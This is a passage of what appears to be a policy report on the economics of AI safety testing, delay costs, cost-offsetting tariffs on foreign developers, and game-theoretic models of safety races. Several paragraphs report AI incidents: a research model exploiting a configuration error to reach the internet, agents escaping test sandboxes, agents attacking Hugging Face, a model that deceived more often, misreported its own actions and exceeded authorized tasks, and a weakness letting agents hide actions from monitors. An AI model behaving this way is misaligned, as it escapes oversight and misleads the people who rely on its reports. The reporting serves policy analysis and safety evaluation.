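Companies would not let testing go that far. They would run fewer tests or give the model less time on each, and would have weaker evidence of safety as a result. The calculation also applies only to computing, and there is no reason to expect wages and auditors' fees to rise eighteenfold a year. Brundage and colleagues think automation could make audits cheaper, but also that auditors may need to spend more on computing as the stakes rise, which could cancel out the saving.

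Testing could also fall behind for reasons other than money. Anthropic warns in its share prospectus that using AI to speed up its own research may advance its models' capabilities faster than it can develop and check safety measures for them, according to *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test*.

The evidence therefore supports The Future Society's assumption about audit costs, since a developer can still audit a larger model for a sum that is negligible relative to its finances. But the benchmark prices suggest that the computing used in internal evaluation has grown faster than the group assumed.

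### A cost per model, whatever the sales

Safety testing is a fixed cost, because once a developer has tested a model, it can sell the model to another million customers without testing it again. A $10 million test programme is 1 percent of revenue for a model that earns $1 billion, and 0.1 percent for one that earns $10 billion.

Some other safety spending grows with use. A company that filters dangerous requests must run the filter on every message, and more customers mean more suspicious accounts to investigate. These costs are more like a steel mill's pollution-control costs, which rise with each tonne produced. Testing is closer to getting a new medicine approved, which a company pays for before selling any of it.

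A rival that skips safety testing saves about the same amount whether it has a thousand customers or a hundred million. Because an extra customer adds nothing to the testing bill, the saving gives the rival little reason to lower its prices. It mainly makes launching a model cheaper, which matters most to a small company with few sales to cover that cost.

The cost of safety testing recurs because models change after release. Brundage and colleagues explain that a developer usually has many versions in use, including cheaper ones and ones adapted for particular customers. Giving a model a new tool or relaxing a filter can change how dangerous it is, so an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks. A company that updates its models often will have to test more often.

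Developers can avoid starting again each time. Buhl and colleagues suggest that a safety case could include a margin for improvement, such as a year's expected gains from better instructions and supporting software. The developer would write a new case only when the model's gains exceeded that margin. The EU Code similarly exempts models from outside testing if they are as safe as an earlier one.

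A developer can also report the same test results to several governments. If it has tested whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon, it can report the results to regulators in both Brussels and Sacramento. It may have to write the report differently for each government, but it does not have to repeat the test. A second set of similar rules therefore costs much less than the first.

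### What a pause or a late release costs

Delay cost is what a developer loses when safety work postpones training or release. Both happened at OpenAI in September 2026.

The first delay began when a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models while it strengthened its defences. The pause covered reinforcement learning, in which a model improves through trial and reward, and OpenAI's internal use of these models. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company's statement that training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began.

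OpenAI spent some of that time testing its restricted research systems by having teams of AI agents try to break out of them. The agents found previously unknown software flaws that let them escape and reach the internet. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes the changes the company made, including offline environments for training and evaluation.

Before that pause ended, OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, its next flagship model, which it had planned to launch in October. In internal tests, the model behaved deceptively more often than its predecessor and sometimes gave a false account of what it had done, according to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026). It also tended to go beyond the tasks it was authorized to do. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar"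 and that safety always involves a trade-off.

OpenAI did not lose everything it had spent on the model. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* reports that the company plans to train the model further for later versions of GPT-6. But Anthropic launched a new model, Sonnet 5.5, on the day the news came out.

Anthropic postponed training a model over security concerns, but neither it nor OpenAI described these delays as compliance with a law. Jain attributed the Astra decision to OpenAI's own standards. The three cases therefore show how much time safety work can take, but not how much time regulation takes. A developer in a country with weak rules would avoid such delays only if it also cared less about leaks and unreliable products, or about its reputation.

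Governments could require such delays. Asianet Newsable reports that Florida's attorney general has asked a court to stop OpenAI from releasing new models without outside safety checks. The effect on OpenAI would depend on how long the checks took and whether its rivals also had to wait for them.

A delay of a few weeks matters because a lead in AI does not last long. The median time a model has spent in first place on Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks, is about seven weeks. A developer that finished the best model and then waited four weeks for evaluators could lose more than half of its time in first place.

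Customers seem to notice when a company falls behind, though first place on an index does not guarantee sales. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter of 2026 partly to a period when its models were weaker compared with those of OpenAI and others. He also mentions claims that customers use AI less in that season. Anthropic still grew 45 percent in those three months, so a company can fall behind for a time and keep growing quickly.

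A developer that pauses training may also have to pay for computing power it cannot use as planned. Many of Anthropic's computing contracts cannot be cancelled or require payment regardless of use, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* (2026). Tom's Hardware's estimate of at least $5.93 billion for six months of Anthropic's computing for training, research and internal use works out to about $360 million for eleven days.

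At Anthropic's rate of spending in early 2026, an 11-day pause could have wasted at most about $360 million of computing. A pause rarely stops all research, and the company could use the free chips to serve customers or to run tests, as OpenAI did when it attacked its own defences. But even if only a tenth of the computing stood idle, the waste would be $36 million, enough to pay for dozens of audits.

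### The cost of one week

The loss from a late release is harder to measure, because nobody knows what the model would have earned. A worked example gives an idea of how large the loss is.

Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, which Mowshowitz takes from Bloomberg's reporting. That is about $67 billion a year, which the example rounds down to $65 billion. Suppose that a new model would raise revenue by 5 percent. This is an assumption, but a modest one for a company that grew by 45 percent in what Mowshowitz considers a disappointing quarter. The revenue that the company gives up by releasing the model one week late is then:

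$65 billion × 5% ÷ 52 = $62.5 million

This is more than a hundred times the price of the lightest audit and about sixty times the starting price of a second-level one. The company would lose $1 million, enough for a second-level audit, in less than three hours.

The lost profit is smaller than the lost revenue because the company avoids the cost of serving the customers it did not get. According to figures from Tom's Hardware, Anthropic spent at most 19 percent of its revenue in early 2026 on computing to serve customers. Subtracting that share from the lost revenue leaves about $51 million in lost profit for the week.

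The result is proportional to the 5 percent figure. If a model added only 1 percent, each week of delay would cost the company $12.5 million in revenue, still far more than an audit. A week's delay would cost less than $1 million only if the model added less than about 0.1 percent.

The size of the developer matters just as much. The next table holds the 5 percent constant and varies the revenue. The last column shows four weeks, which would be the delay if evaluators took the twenty business days that the EU's Code recommends and the developer could not release the model until they finished.

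| Yearly revenue | Revenue lost in one week | Revenue lost in four weeks |
|---|---|---|
| $500 million | $0.48 million | $1.9 million |
| $5 billion | $4.8 million | $19 million |
| $65 billion | $62.5 million | $250 million |

A week's delay would cost a company with $500 million in revenue, the level at which SB 53's heavier duties begin, about as much as the lightest audit. For smaller companies, the audit fee is probably the greater burden. For the largest companies, the fee is trivial compared with the cost of delay. A four-week wait for one model would cost them more than a year of employing the 355 engineers that Meta assigned to the Digital Markets Act.

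The example counts the week's revenue as permanently lost. That is right if the company will replace this model with its next one on a fixed date, because the delay then shortens the time it has to sell this model. The loss is smaller if some customers buy a week later and stay longer, and larger if they sign a contract with a rival in the meantime.

It also leaves out the effect on later research, since developers use their best models to build the next ones. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as claiming that the company will lose to its rivals unless its AI systems learn to improve themselves. A company that believes this will worry about a week's delay in training even if its sales don't fall.

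### What testing can save

A developer has to weigh these losses against the accidents that testing prevents. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its AI agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). In July, some of its agents attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and the company then began a broad review of its models' activity. Such incidents take up staff time and can damage a company's reputation. They can also cause the delays that it hoped to avoid by testing less, as the September pause shows.

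Testers find problems that companies have missed. The Straits Times reports that the outside evaluators METR and Redwood Research found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a trial review in 2026. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the company's monitors. OpenAI said it had since fixed every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not confirmed this.

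Nobody has published an estimate of how many incidents a given amount of testing prevents, but a small reduction in risk could cover an audit's cost. If an incident would delay a $65 billion company's new model by one week, a $1 million audit would pay for itself by reducing the chance of that incident by 1.6 percentage points, assuming the audit itself does not delay the release.

It also counts only the developer's losses. When an AI agent breaks into another organisation's computers, much of the harm falls on that organisation. A test that would prevent more harm than it costs can therefore still look like a bad bargain to the company that has to pay for it.

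Whether an audit delays a release depends on when the auditors do their work. A second-level audit takes months, longer than most models stay in first place, so starting one when a model is ready for sale would make little sense. But much of the audit concerns how the company makes decisions, protects its systems and follows its own rules, which auditors can study while engineers are still training the model. Brundage and colleagues suggest examining these slow-changing matters periodically, reviewing major changes as they happen and using automatic monitoring for the rest.

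The tests that most often delay a release need the finished model. Developers can start testing unfinished versions and then check whether the results still apply to the finished model, which might reduce a four-week wait to a few days. This has limits, because the last stages of training can change how a model behaves. The problems with GPT-6.1 Astra, for example, were so serious that OpenAI could not solve them by October.

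A developer also loses less from delay when its rivals have to wait too. It still earns less from the new model for a few weeks, but it does not lose its place to a competitor. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's prospectus shows that the company is willing to let outside evaluators work inside it whatever its rivals do, but will slow model development only as part of an industry-wide effort.

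## How a cost-offsetting tariff would be set, and when it would pay a developer to comply

To offset what a foreign developer saves under weaker rules, a government would first have to convert that saving into a tariff rate. The obvious method gives a rate so low that almost any developer would do better to pay the tariff than comply with the stricter rules. The formulas and calculations below are original to this report, but the company figures come from published accounts.

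### From the cost gap to a rate

The calculation uses four quantities, all for a single year:

- K is the compliance cost, or what the developer would have to spend to meet the importing country's rules.
- C is the developer's total cost.
- R is its revenue from all countries.
- m is the share of that revenue that it earns in the importing country.

If compliance would add 2 percent to a developer's costs, a 2 percent duty seems to match it. The rate is therefore K/C. The developer's sales in the importing country are worth mR, so a developer that does not comply pays:

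duty = (K/C) × mR = K × (mR/C)

Suppose that the government exempts any developer that complies. Such a developer pays K and no duty, so complying is cheaper only if the duty would have been larger than K. That happens only when:

mR > C

The compliance cost, K, cancels out of the condition. Whether the rule costs $1 million or $1 billion to meet, a developer gains by complying only if its sales in the importing country exceed its worldwide costs. Hardly any companies meet this condition. A developer that earned 30 percent of its revenue in the importing country would need total revenue of more than 3.3 times its costs.

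The duty is too small to make compliance worthwhile because a developer tests a model once and sells it everywhere. Skipping the tests saves it money on sales in every country, but the importing country can tax only the sales made there. If the developer's revenue just covers its costs, a country that accounts for 30 percent of its sales takes back 30 percent of the saving. That is enough to protect domestic competitors, who face the developer's cost advantage only on those sales. But to avoid the duty, the developer would have to pay the full cost of testing, which is more than the duty itself.

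A government could instead divide K by revenue, on the grounds that customs officers apply a duty to prices and not to costs. At the rate K/R, the developer pays:

duty = (K/R) × mR = mK

Since m cannot be more than 1, the developer never saves money by complying, and it breaks even only if it makes all its sales in the importing country.

The duty equals the compliance cost when the tariff rate is K/(mR). This rate is C/(mR) times the cost gap, and whether a tariff could plausibly change what a developer does depends on the size of that multiple.

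### The calculation with Anthropic's accounts

Anthropic is only a stand-in for a rival under weaker rules, because it is an American company that already tests its models. But few frontier developers have published such detailed accounts. Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings* puts its 2025 operating expenses at $12.65 billion, and its revenue that year was $4.59 billion.

The example assumes that m is 30 percent, a high value that favors the tariff. The United States accounted for nearly two-thirds of Anthropic's 2025 sales, according to Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026), so all other countries together accounted for a little more than a third.

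With these figures, Anthropic's sales in the importing country are $1.38 billion and mR/C is 0.11, so the duty recovers 11 percent of the compliance cost. Complying would pay only if the rate were more than about nine times the cost gap. With Epoch AI's lower estimate of Anthropic's costs, the duty recovers 14 percent and the multiple is about seven. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* reports that the costs in the filing include a $1.5 billion legal settlement. Without the settlement, the duty recovers 12 percent and the multiple is about eight.

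| | Compliance costs 0.1% of total costs | Compliance costs 5% of total costs |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly compliance cost | $13 million | $630 million |
| Duty at a rate equal to the cost gap | $1.4 million | $69 million |
| Rate at which complying breaks even | 0.9% | 46% |
| The same rate with Epoch AI's cost estimate | 0.7% | 36% |

For a cheap rule, a small duty of about 1 percent would be enough, but it would get the developer to do only $13 million of extra safety work. Most estimates of what the present laws cost a large developer are roughly this size.

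A rule that required real sacrifices would need a very high duty. A rate of 46 percent is close to the 50 percent that the United States imposed on Brazil. *America's Own Goal* (Hinz, Lohmann and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Kiel Institute, a German economic research centre, examines that tariff shock among others.

Even that rate might not work, because the developer could leave the market. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic's gross margin in 2025 was 40 percent, so it kept 40 cents of each dollar of revenue after paying for the computing that served its customers. At that margin, its $1.38 billion of sales in the importing country would have contributed about $550 million. If complying cost $630 million, the company would lose less by leaving, and neither a tariff at any rate nor a ban on untested models would make it comply.

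The limit rises as margins improve. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic kept 85 cents of each dollar of revenue after the cost of running its models in the first half of 2026, up from 12 cents a year earlier. A developer might also accept losses in a country where it expects to grow.

### Developers that lose money and developers in profit

The multiple depends on how a developer's revenue compares with its costs, and that comparison can change within months. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026 and an operating loss of $567 million in the third. The company attributed the loss mainly to computing power bought on expensive short-term contracts. *Anthropic revised S-1* (Financial Express) gives its revenue for the first nine months of the year as $33.24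 billion. Adding its operating losses for the same period gives costs of about $34.5 billion.

The next table keeps m at 30 percent throughout. The figures for the two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, come from Epoch AI.

| Developer and period | Revenue | Costs | Share of compliance cost that the duty recovers | Rate needed, as a multiple of the cost gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.59 billion | $12.65 billion | 11% | 9 |
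| Anthropic, second quarter of 2026 | $11.56 billion | $10.59 billion | 33% | 3 |
| Anthropic, first nine months of 2026 | $33.24 billion | $34.5 billion | 29% | 3.5 |
| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | $53 million | $314 million | 5% | 20 |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $27 million | $312 million | 3% | 39 |

Being profitable only slightly lowers the share of sales a developer must make in the importing country before complying becomes cheaper than paying a duty equal to the cost gap. In its profitable second quarter, Anthropic would still have needed to make 92 percent of its sales there.

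MiniMax and Z.ai are closer to the rivals that American politicians worry about, but a tariff would barely affect them. A tariff takes a share of sales, and in these periods the two companies sold little and covered most of their spending with investors' money. If compliance cost about 1 percent of a company's total costs, the duty would have to be around 20 percent for MiniMax and 39 percent for Z.ai to make complying worthwhile. Both companies may have grown since, and the required duties would fall if sales rose faster than spending.

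### Taxing a country or taxing a developer

All these results assume that a developer can avoid the duty by complying. As in the earlier example of a $2 duty, a tariff on every developer from a country gives none of them a reason to comply, however high the rate.

A government might soften the rule by recalculating the rate each year from the average cost gap among the country's developers. If there were five developers of equal size and one complied, the rate would fall by a fifth for all of them. If each had Anthropic's 2025 finances, the company that complied would get back about 2 percent of what it spent on safety work, and its four competitors would get the same reduction without spending anything.

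A country-wide duty might still influence the exporting country's government, which could end the duty by passing a safety law. Developers there would have a financial reason to support such a law only if the duty cost them more than compliance would. A duty set at the cost gap does not meet this condition.

A developer-specific duty exempts each company that proves it has complied, so the government can set the rate at ten or twenty times the cost gap without harming compliant companies. At that rate, the tariff takes far more from a non-compliant developer than the advantage that developer has in the importing country, and is better described as a penalty than an offset. A government that defended its tariff as a way to restore fair competition would find such a rate hard to justify.

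It could try to avoid the problem by cutting each developer's duty in proportion to its compliance spending. But at a rate equal to the cost gap, the developer would save very little. Each extra dollar Anthropic spent on safety in 2025 would have cut its duty by 11 cents.

Proving compliance also costs money. If compliance made up 0.1 percent of total costs, Anthropic's duty would have been $1.4 million. Claiming the exemption would have saved that amount, but a second-level audit, at Brundage and colleagues' starting price of about $1 million, would have used up most of the saving. Even a company that already did all the required work might decide that the claim was not worth making.

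American tariffs provide some evidence on how companies respond to exemptions. Goods that meet the conditions of the US trade agreement with Mexico and Canada can enter the United States on better terms. NBER's *The Pass-Through of US Tariffs* (2026) summarises research by the economists Gita Gopinath and Brent Neiman on the 2025 tariffs. In 2024, importers used the agreement for less than half of the trade that Gopinath and Neiman measured. By September 2025, when ordinary tariffs were much higher, they used it for nearly 90 percent.

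So companies do claim an exemption once it is valuable enough. But many of these goods had probably met the conditions all along, and their sellers skipped the paperwork while tariffs were low. An exemption for safe AI developers might likewise reward, at first, companies that already test their models.

Gopinath and Neiman also found that importers paid an average rate of 14.1 percent in September 2025, when the official average was 27.4 percent. Part of the difference came from exemptions for particular products and companies, and the rest from shipping delays, greater use of the trade agreement, and evasion or uneven enforcement. If a duty on AI collected only half of what its rate implied, the multiple for Anthropic in 2025 would rise from nine to about eighteen.

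### When buyers pay the duty

The formulas treat the duty as the developer's expense, but a developer can pass some or all of it on to customers by raising prices. The share passed on is called pass-through.

*Who Is Paying for the 2025 U.S. Tariffs* (Amiti et al., 2026) illustrates pass-through with a 25 percent duty on a product that sells for $100. If the exporter keeps its price at $100, the buyer pays $125 and pass-through is complete. If the exporter cuts its price to $80, the buyer still pays $100 and pass-through is zero. If the exporter cuts its price to $96, the buyer pays $120, an increase of $20 out of a possible $25, so pass-through is 80 percent.

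Most studies find that buyers paid nearly all of the 2025 American tariffs. ITIF (2026) reports that Amiti and colleagues estimated the buyers' share at 94 percent for the first eight months of the year. Gopinath and Neiman also estimate 94 percent for 2025, and 80 percent for the tariffs of 2018 and 2019. Hinz and colleagues estimate 96 percent, based on more than 25 million transactions.

The economist Caroline Freund disagrees and estimates that foreign exporters absorbed 47 percent of the burden. Durante and York explain in *Exporters Bore Higher Share of the 2025 Tariffs than Previously Estimated* that she weighted each category of goods by how much of it the United States had imported before the tariffs, so that a $100 trade did not count as much as a $100 billion one. Her method may count some purchases of cheaper, lower-quality goods as price cuts, which would overstate the exporters'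 share.

If a developer passed on 94 percent of a duty and lost no customers, it would bear the other 6 percent. For Anthropic in 2025, the duty rate would then have to be about 150 times the cost gap to make complying worthwhile. But customers usually buy less when prices rise. SGI Europe reports that exporters in the Kiel study kept their prices while the volume of American imports collapsed.

Suppose a developer sells $100 million of AI services in the importing country and keeps 85 cents of each dollar after serving costs, as Anthropic did in early 2026. A 10 percent duty would cost it $10 million if sales and prices stayed the same. Instead, the developer cuts its own price by 0.6 percent, and customers pay 9.4 percent more, including the duty.

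| Fall in the amount customers buy | Developer's lost profit |
|---|---|
| None | $0.6 million |
| 4.7% | $4.6 million |
| 9.4% | $8.5 million |
| 18.8% | $16.5 million |

The price cut accounts for very little of the loss in the last three rows. Lost sales matter so much because serving an extra customer is cheap, so when a customer leaves, the developer's profit falls by most of what that customer paid.

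Economic theory suggests where a developer would fall in this table. If a company already charges the price that maximizes its profit, a small duty costs it about the same whether it raises its price or absorbs the duty, because the profit lost on fewer sales roughly offsets what it recovers through the higher price. The loss is roughly the duty rate times its original sales, as the formulas assume. Passing most of the duty on to customers therefore does not by itself make a tariff harmless to the developer.

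The theory assumes that competitors keep their prices unchanged and that the developer can serve everyone who will pay. If domestic developers raised their own prices in response to the duty, the foreign developer would lose fewer customers. Anthropic has said that demand exceeds its computing power, according to Tom's Hardware. A company with customers waiting can pass on a duty and replace the customers who leave, or sell the same capacity in another country. Its loss would then be nearer the top of the table, and the tariff needed to change its behaviour would be much higher.

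All the pass-through estimates concern goods, and AI services may differ. Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from customers who pay by usage. According to Reuters, the company has warned that many of its biggest customers have no long-term contracts and could reduce or stop their spending. That would make its sales more sensitive to a duty than sales to, say, a car factory tied to one supplier.

Developers also change their prices for other reasons, and these changes would affect revenue far more than a small tariff. Nolan reports that price reductions and discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters of 2026. If Anthropic made 30 percent of its third-quarter sales in the importing country, a 0.5 percent duty on those sales would have come to about $25 million.

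Durante and York describe another way exporters can bear more of a tariff than their prices suggest. The economists Ganapati and Hottman found that exporters hit by the 2018 and 2019 tariffs shipped smaller quantities, which raised their cost per unit, but kept their prices flat. When the economists accounted for the higher unit costs, their estimate of pass-through fell from nearly complete to 60 percent. The effect might be larger for AI developers, because they have to recover very large research costs from the customers who remain.

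### A fixed cost and a duty on every sale

Because testing is a fixed cost and a duty grows with every sale, a tariff at any given rate gives large exporters a reason to comply and small ones a reason to pay. If compliance costs $15 million a year, roughly The Future Society's price for ten models, the amount a developer must sell in the importing country before complying becomes cheaper is:

| Duty rate | Sales at which the duty equals $15 million |
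|---|---|
| 0.1% | $15 billion |
| 1% | $1.5 billion |
| 10% | $150 million |

A model with low sales can still be dangerous. At a 1 percent rate, a new company with a powerful model and $20 million of sales would pay $200,000, much less than the cost of testing, and a developer that gave its model away would pay nothing. The tariff would therefore put little pressure on new companies, which have had the least time to build safety teams.

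The mismatch can also make a tariff stronger than its designers intended. Suppose officials had set the 2026 rate from Anthropic's 2025 accounts. Anthropic's sales then grew so fast that by the third quarter the duty would have been about 1.6 times that quarter's compliance cost, assuming the compliance cost had not changed. Complying would have been cheaper than paying the duty, even though the rate only equalled the previous year's cost gap. The incentive would probably disappear at the next revision, because officials would divide the same compliance cost by much higher total costs and get a lower rate.

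A cost-offsetting tariff works better for safety measures whose cost rises with use, such as filtering dangerous requests. If a filter costs 1 cent per dollar of sales and the developer can run it for one country's customers alone, a 1 percent duty costs the same as the filter. The developer then has no reason to prefer the duty, and a slightly higher rate would make filtering cheaper. But the developer could still leave the filter off in every other country.

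### Adding the cost of delay

K leaves out the cost of delay. If a developer loses profit D by releasing its models later, complying is cheaper only when the duty exceeds K + D.

For the largest companies, D could be much larger than K. Suppose a developer has $65 billion in yearly revenue and $70 billion in costs, close to Anthropic's pace in the third quarter of 2026. A $15 million compliance cost would result in a tariff rate of about 0.02 percent. With 30 percent of its sales in the importing country, the developer would pay a duty of about $4 million a year. Delaying one important model by four weeks could cost it $250 million in revenue, assuming, as before, that the model would raise revenue by 5 percent.

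A duty of about 1.4 percent would cover both the compliance cost and that delay, even if the full $250 million were lost profit. This is more than sixty times the cost gap but still a low tariff. It would be difficult to set, because officials would have to estimate what a model would have earned in the weeks it was not on sale. Domestic developers would want a high estimate and foreign developers a low one.

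## How competing developers divide spending between safety and performance when costs or revenues change

A developer that spends more on safety has less to spend on performance, and it may lose customers to a rival that chose differently. Comparing the cost of a duty with the cost of compliance leaves out this competition. A duty could affect how developers divide their spending even if compliant developers are not exempt, because it makes winning customers less valuable. Since 2023, economists have built several models of this competition. None includes a tariff, but the equations in some of them can be used to work out a tariff's effect.

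The most useful study is *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023), which examines how the price of computing power affects the safety of competing developers' systems.

### A contest with a shared risk of disaster

In this model, each developer buys computing power at a price r per unit. It uses an amount x to improve its system's performance and an amount y to make the system safer. Performance p and safety s are then:

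p = B × x^β

s = A × y^α × p^(−θ)

A and B measure how productive the developer is at each kind of work, and α and β measure the returns to extra computing power. If β is 0.5, for example, a developer needs four times as much computing power to double performance.

The exponent θ (theta) measures how much harder it becomes to make a system safe as its performance improves. If θ is 1, doubling performance halves s unless the developer does more safety work. If θ is near or below zero, performance and safety conflict little or not at all. Jensen and colleagues suggest self-driving cars as an example, since few people would buy one that was not both capable and safe.

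Experiments on neural networks support the formula for performance, but Jensen and colleagues acknowledge that there is far less research on how safety grows with computing power.

The quantity s is the odds that a developer avoids causing a disaster. If s is 9, the odds are nine to one, or a 90 percent chance. The combined chance that no developer causes a disaster is σ (sigma). If two developers each have a 90 percent chance of avoiding one, σ is 81 percent.

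The developers compete for a prize worth 1. Each developer's chance of winning, q, is its share of the total performance, so one that performs twice as well as its only rival wins two times out of three. If a disaster happens, nobody gets the prize and each developer also loses an amount d. A developer's expected payoff is:

σq − (1 − σ)d − r(x + y)

Spending on performance helps only the developer that pays for it, while spending on safety also protects its rivals. Each developer therefore has a reason to spend less on safety than it would if they all decided jointly, even if a disaster would ruin that developer.

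The equations have no simple general solution, so Jensen and colleagues solved them by computer. Starting from a guess, the program finds each developer's best response to the others and repeats this until no developer would gain by changing its plan, a result called a Nash equilibrium. Their claims are based on patterns that held across the many parameter values they tried, not on mathematical proofs.

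### When dearer computing power makes AI safer

The first claim is that, when developers are identical, a higher price of computing power makes a disaster less likely if and only if θ is greater than α/β.

When the price of computing power rises, developers buy less of it for both safety and performance. Less safety work makes a system more dangerous, but lower performance makes it easier to keep safe. The net effect depends on which of these is stronger. If a developer multiplies both amounts of computing power by c, its safety s is multiplied by c^(α − θβ).

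Jensen and colleagues illustrate the claim with α and β both equal to 0.5, which sets the threshold for θ at 1. If a developer halves all of its computing power, s rises by 19 percent when θ is 1.5, falls by 16 percent when θ is 0.5, and does not change when θ is 1.

Nobody has measured θ for frontier models. Jensen and colleagues cite one experiment in which helpful and harmless language models improved similarly as they grew larger, and treat it as a sign that cheaper computing power might make AI safer. The cost of testing the best models is rising rapidly, which suggests that safety may be getting harder, although testing is only one part of making a model safe.

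### What a tariff does in this model

The next step is not in Jensen and colleagues' paper. Suppose that a duty takes a fraction t of the prize, whichever developer wins. The expected payoff becomes:

(1 − t)σq − (1 − σ)d − r(x + y)

Dividing a payoff by a fixed number does not change which plan gives the highest payoff. Dividing this one by 1 − t gives:

σq − (1 − σ) × d/(1 − t) − r/(1 − t) × (x + y)

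This is the original payoff with a higher disaster cost, d, and a higher price of computing power, r. A tariff that cuts the prize by a fraction t therefore has the same effect on developers as multiplying both d and r by 1/(1 − t).

The higher disaster cost encourages safety because developers have more to lose relative to what they could win. The higher price of computing power encourages safety only if θ is above α/β. If θ is below that threshold, the higher price discourages safety, partly or fully offsetting the effect of the higher disaster cost.

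Both effects are tiny at the duty rates that a small cost gap would justify. A 1 percent cut in the prize has the same effect as raising both the disaster cost and the price of computing power by 1.01 percent. A 1 percent duty would cut the prize by only about 0.3 percent if the winner made 30 percent of its sales in the importing country.

The table shows results for two identical developers when α and β are 0.5, A is 10, B is 1 and r is 0.1. These values are arbitrary, so the changes in risk matter more than the levels. The larger cut, 13.8 percent, is the share of revenue that the 46 percent duty in the earlier Anthropic example would take from a developer with 30 percent of its sales in the importing country.

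| θ | Disaster cost, as a multiple of the prize | Disaster risk with no duty | Risk after a 1% cut | Risk after a 13.8% cut | Change in safety spending after a 13.8% cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 28.05% | 28.09% | 28.64% | −13% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 19.63% | 19.62% | 19.35% | −6% |
| 1.5 | 0 | 23.17% | 23.14% | 22.79% | −15% |

A 1 percent cut changes the risk by at most 0.04 percentage points, and the much larger cut changes it by only about half a percentage point. The first two rows differ only in the disaster cost, yet the duty raises the risk in one and lowers it in the other.

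Safety spending falls in all three cases, including the two in which a disaster becomes less likely. Developers spend less on safety because there is less to win, but they also spend less on performance, which can leave their systems safer overall. If a government wanted developers to do more safety work, this duty would have the opposite effect.

### A duty on one developer

In practice, a tariff would usually apply only to foreign developers. If the two developers start out identical, a very small duty on one changes the risk of disaster by half as much as the same duty on both, because both affect that risk equally. Whether the duty raises or lowers the risk still depends on θ and the disaster cost.

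Jensen and colleagues' second claim is that, if the disaster cost is above zero, a government can make a disaster as unlikely as it likes by giving one developer cheap enough computing power. The other developers eventually cannot compete, so the favoured one no longer needs to worry about performance and can spend heavily on safety.

The claim would support a tariff that protects a careful domestic developer only if the tariff gave that developer an overwhelming advantage. Jensen and colleagues found that as a subsidy to one developer grows, the risk of disaster often rises before it falls. A duty below 1 percent would not drive out any serious rival, and even with a very high duty, the rival could still sell in other countries. The claim also assumes that the prize has a fixed value. If better performance is valuable in itself, the favoured developer has a reason to keep pursuing it.

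When developers differ in productivity, the effect of cheaper computing power on safety depends on which developer receives it. In one set of examples, Jensen and colleagues made one developer twice as productive at improving performance and halved the price of computing power for one or both. Helping only the stronger developer was safest when θ was moderately high, and helping neither was safest when θ was higher still. When θ was low, helping the stronger developer could be less safe than helping the weaker one, because a developer that fell further behind cut its safety work to keep up.

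A duty on one developer makes the race more expensive, while a subsidy to the other makes it cheaper. But both widen the gap between the developers, so a duty on a weaker foreign rival could also lead that rival to do less safety work.

When developers worry about disasters to different degrees, helping the less worried one was safer than helping the more worried one in many of Jensen and colleagues' examples. The less worried developer is quicker to sacrifice safety under competitive pressure, so giving it an advantage removes some of its reason to do so, while the more worried developer stays fairly careful either way. This is the most awkward result for supporters of a tariff, because a duty on the less worried developer would increase the pressure on it.

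A tariff can improve safety if one developer wrongly believes that safety is very easy to achieve and the tariff helps its more realistic rival. This holds when their beliefs differ enough and only the winner of the contest can cause a disaster. If every developer can cause one, helping the more realistic developer is not always safer.

An experiment offers some support for the worry that developers who fall behind will act less safely. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) linked participants' unsafe choices to their position in a short, simplified race and to their opponent's behaviour. The researchers found these patterns while exploring the data, not through tests they had planned. The experiment also varied only participants' private risk, so it cannot show how people respond when the prize shrinks.

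### Models in which a duty has no effect

In Jensen and colleagues' model, a duty changes developers' behaviour because it reduces the prize without reducing what they pay for computing power or lose in a disaster. Some newer models leave out both, and in them a duty on all of a developer's profits would not change its behaviour.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose at every moment how quickly to develop AI, from a complete pause to full speed. Safety knowledge advances at a steady rate. Whenever the leading firm's system is ahead of that knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. A firm's profits grow with its own capability and shrink with its rival's, and development costs nothing.

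A 10 percent duty on a firm's profits would leave it with 90 percent of what it would otherwise earn under every plan, so the plan that was best before the duty would still be best afterwards. The same is true of a 50 percent duty, whether it applies to one firm or both.

An earlier paper by Fudenberg and Koh, *Racing to Ruin* (2026), helps explain why. In its model, a firm that stops developing cannot start again. When deciding whether to stop, the firm compares the risk of disaster with the percentage by which further progress would raise its profits if its rival made no progress. If progress would raise profits by 2 percent a month and the risk of disaster is 1 percent a month, the firm continues. A duty that reduces profits by the same proportion before and after the progress leaves the gain at 2 percent.

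Real developers pay heavily for computing power, so a duty may still have an effect. But in these models, it works only through costs that it does not reduce in proportion. Fudenberg and Koh find that other changes have a more direct effect. Firms are more likely to hold back when the danger is greater, when safety knowledge advances faster, and when they care more about future profits. They are less likely to hold back when they can hide their latest capabilities from each other, because a firm that secretly speeds up can build a larger lead before its rival responds.

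### How large a cut in the prize would slow a race

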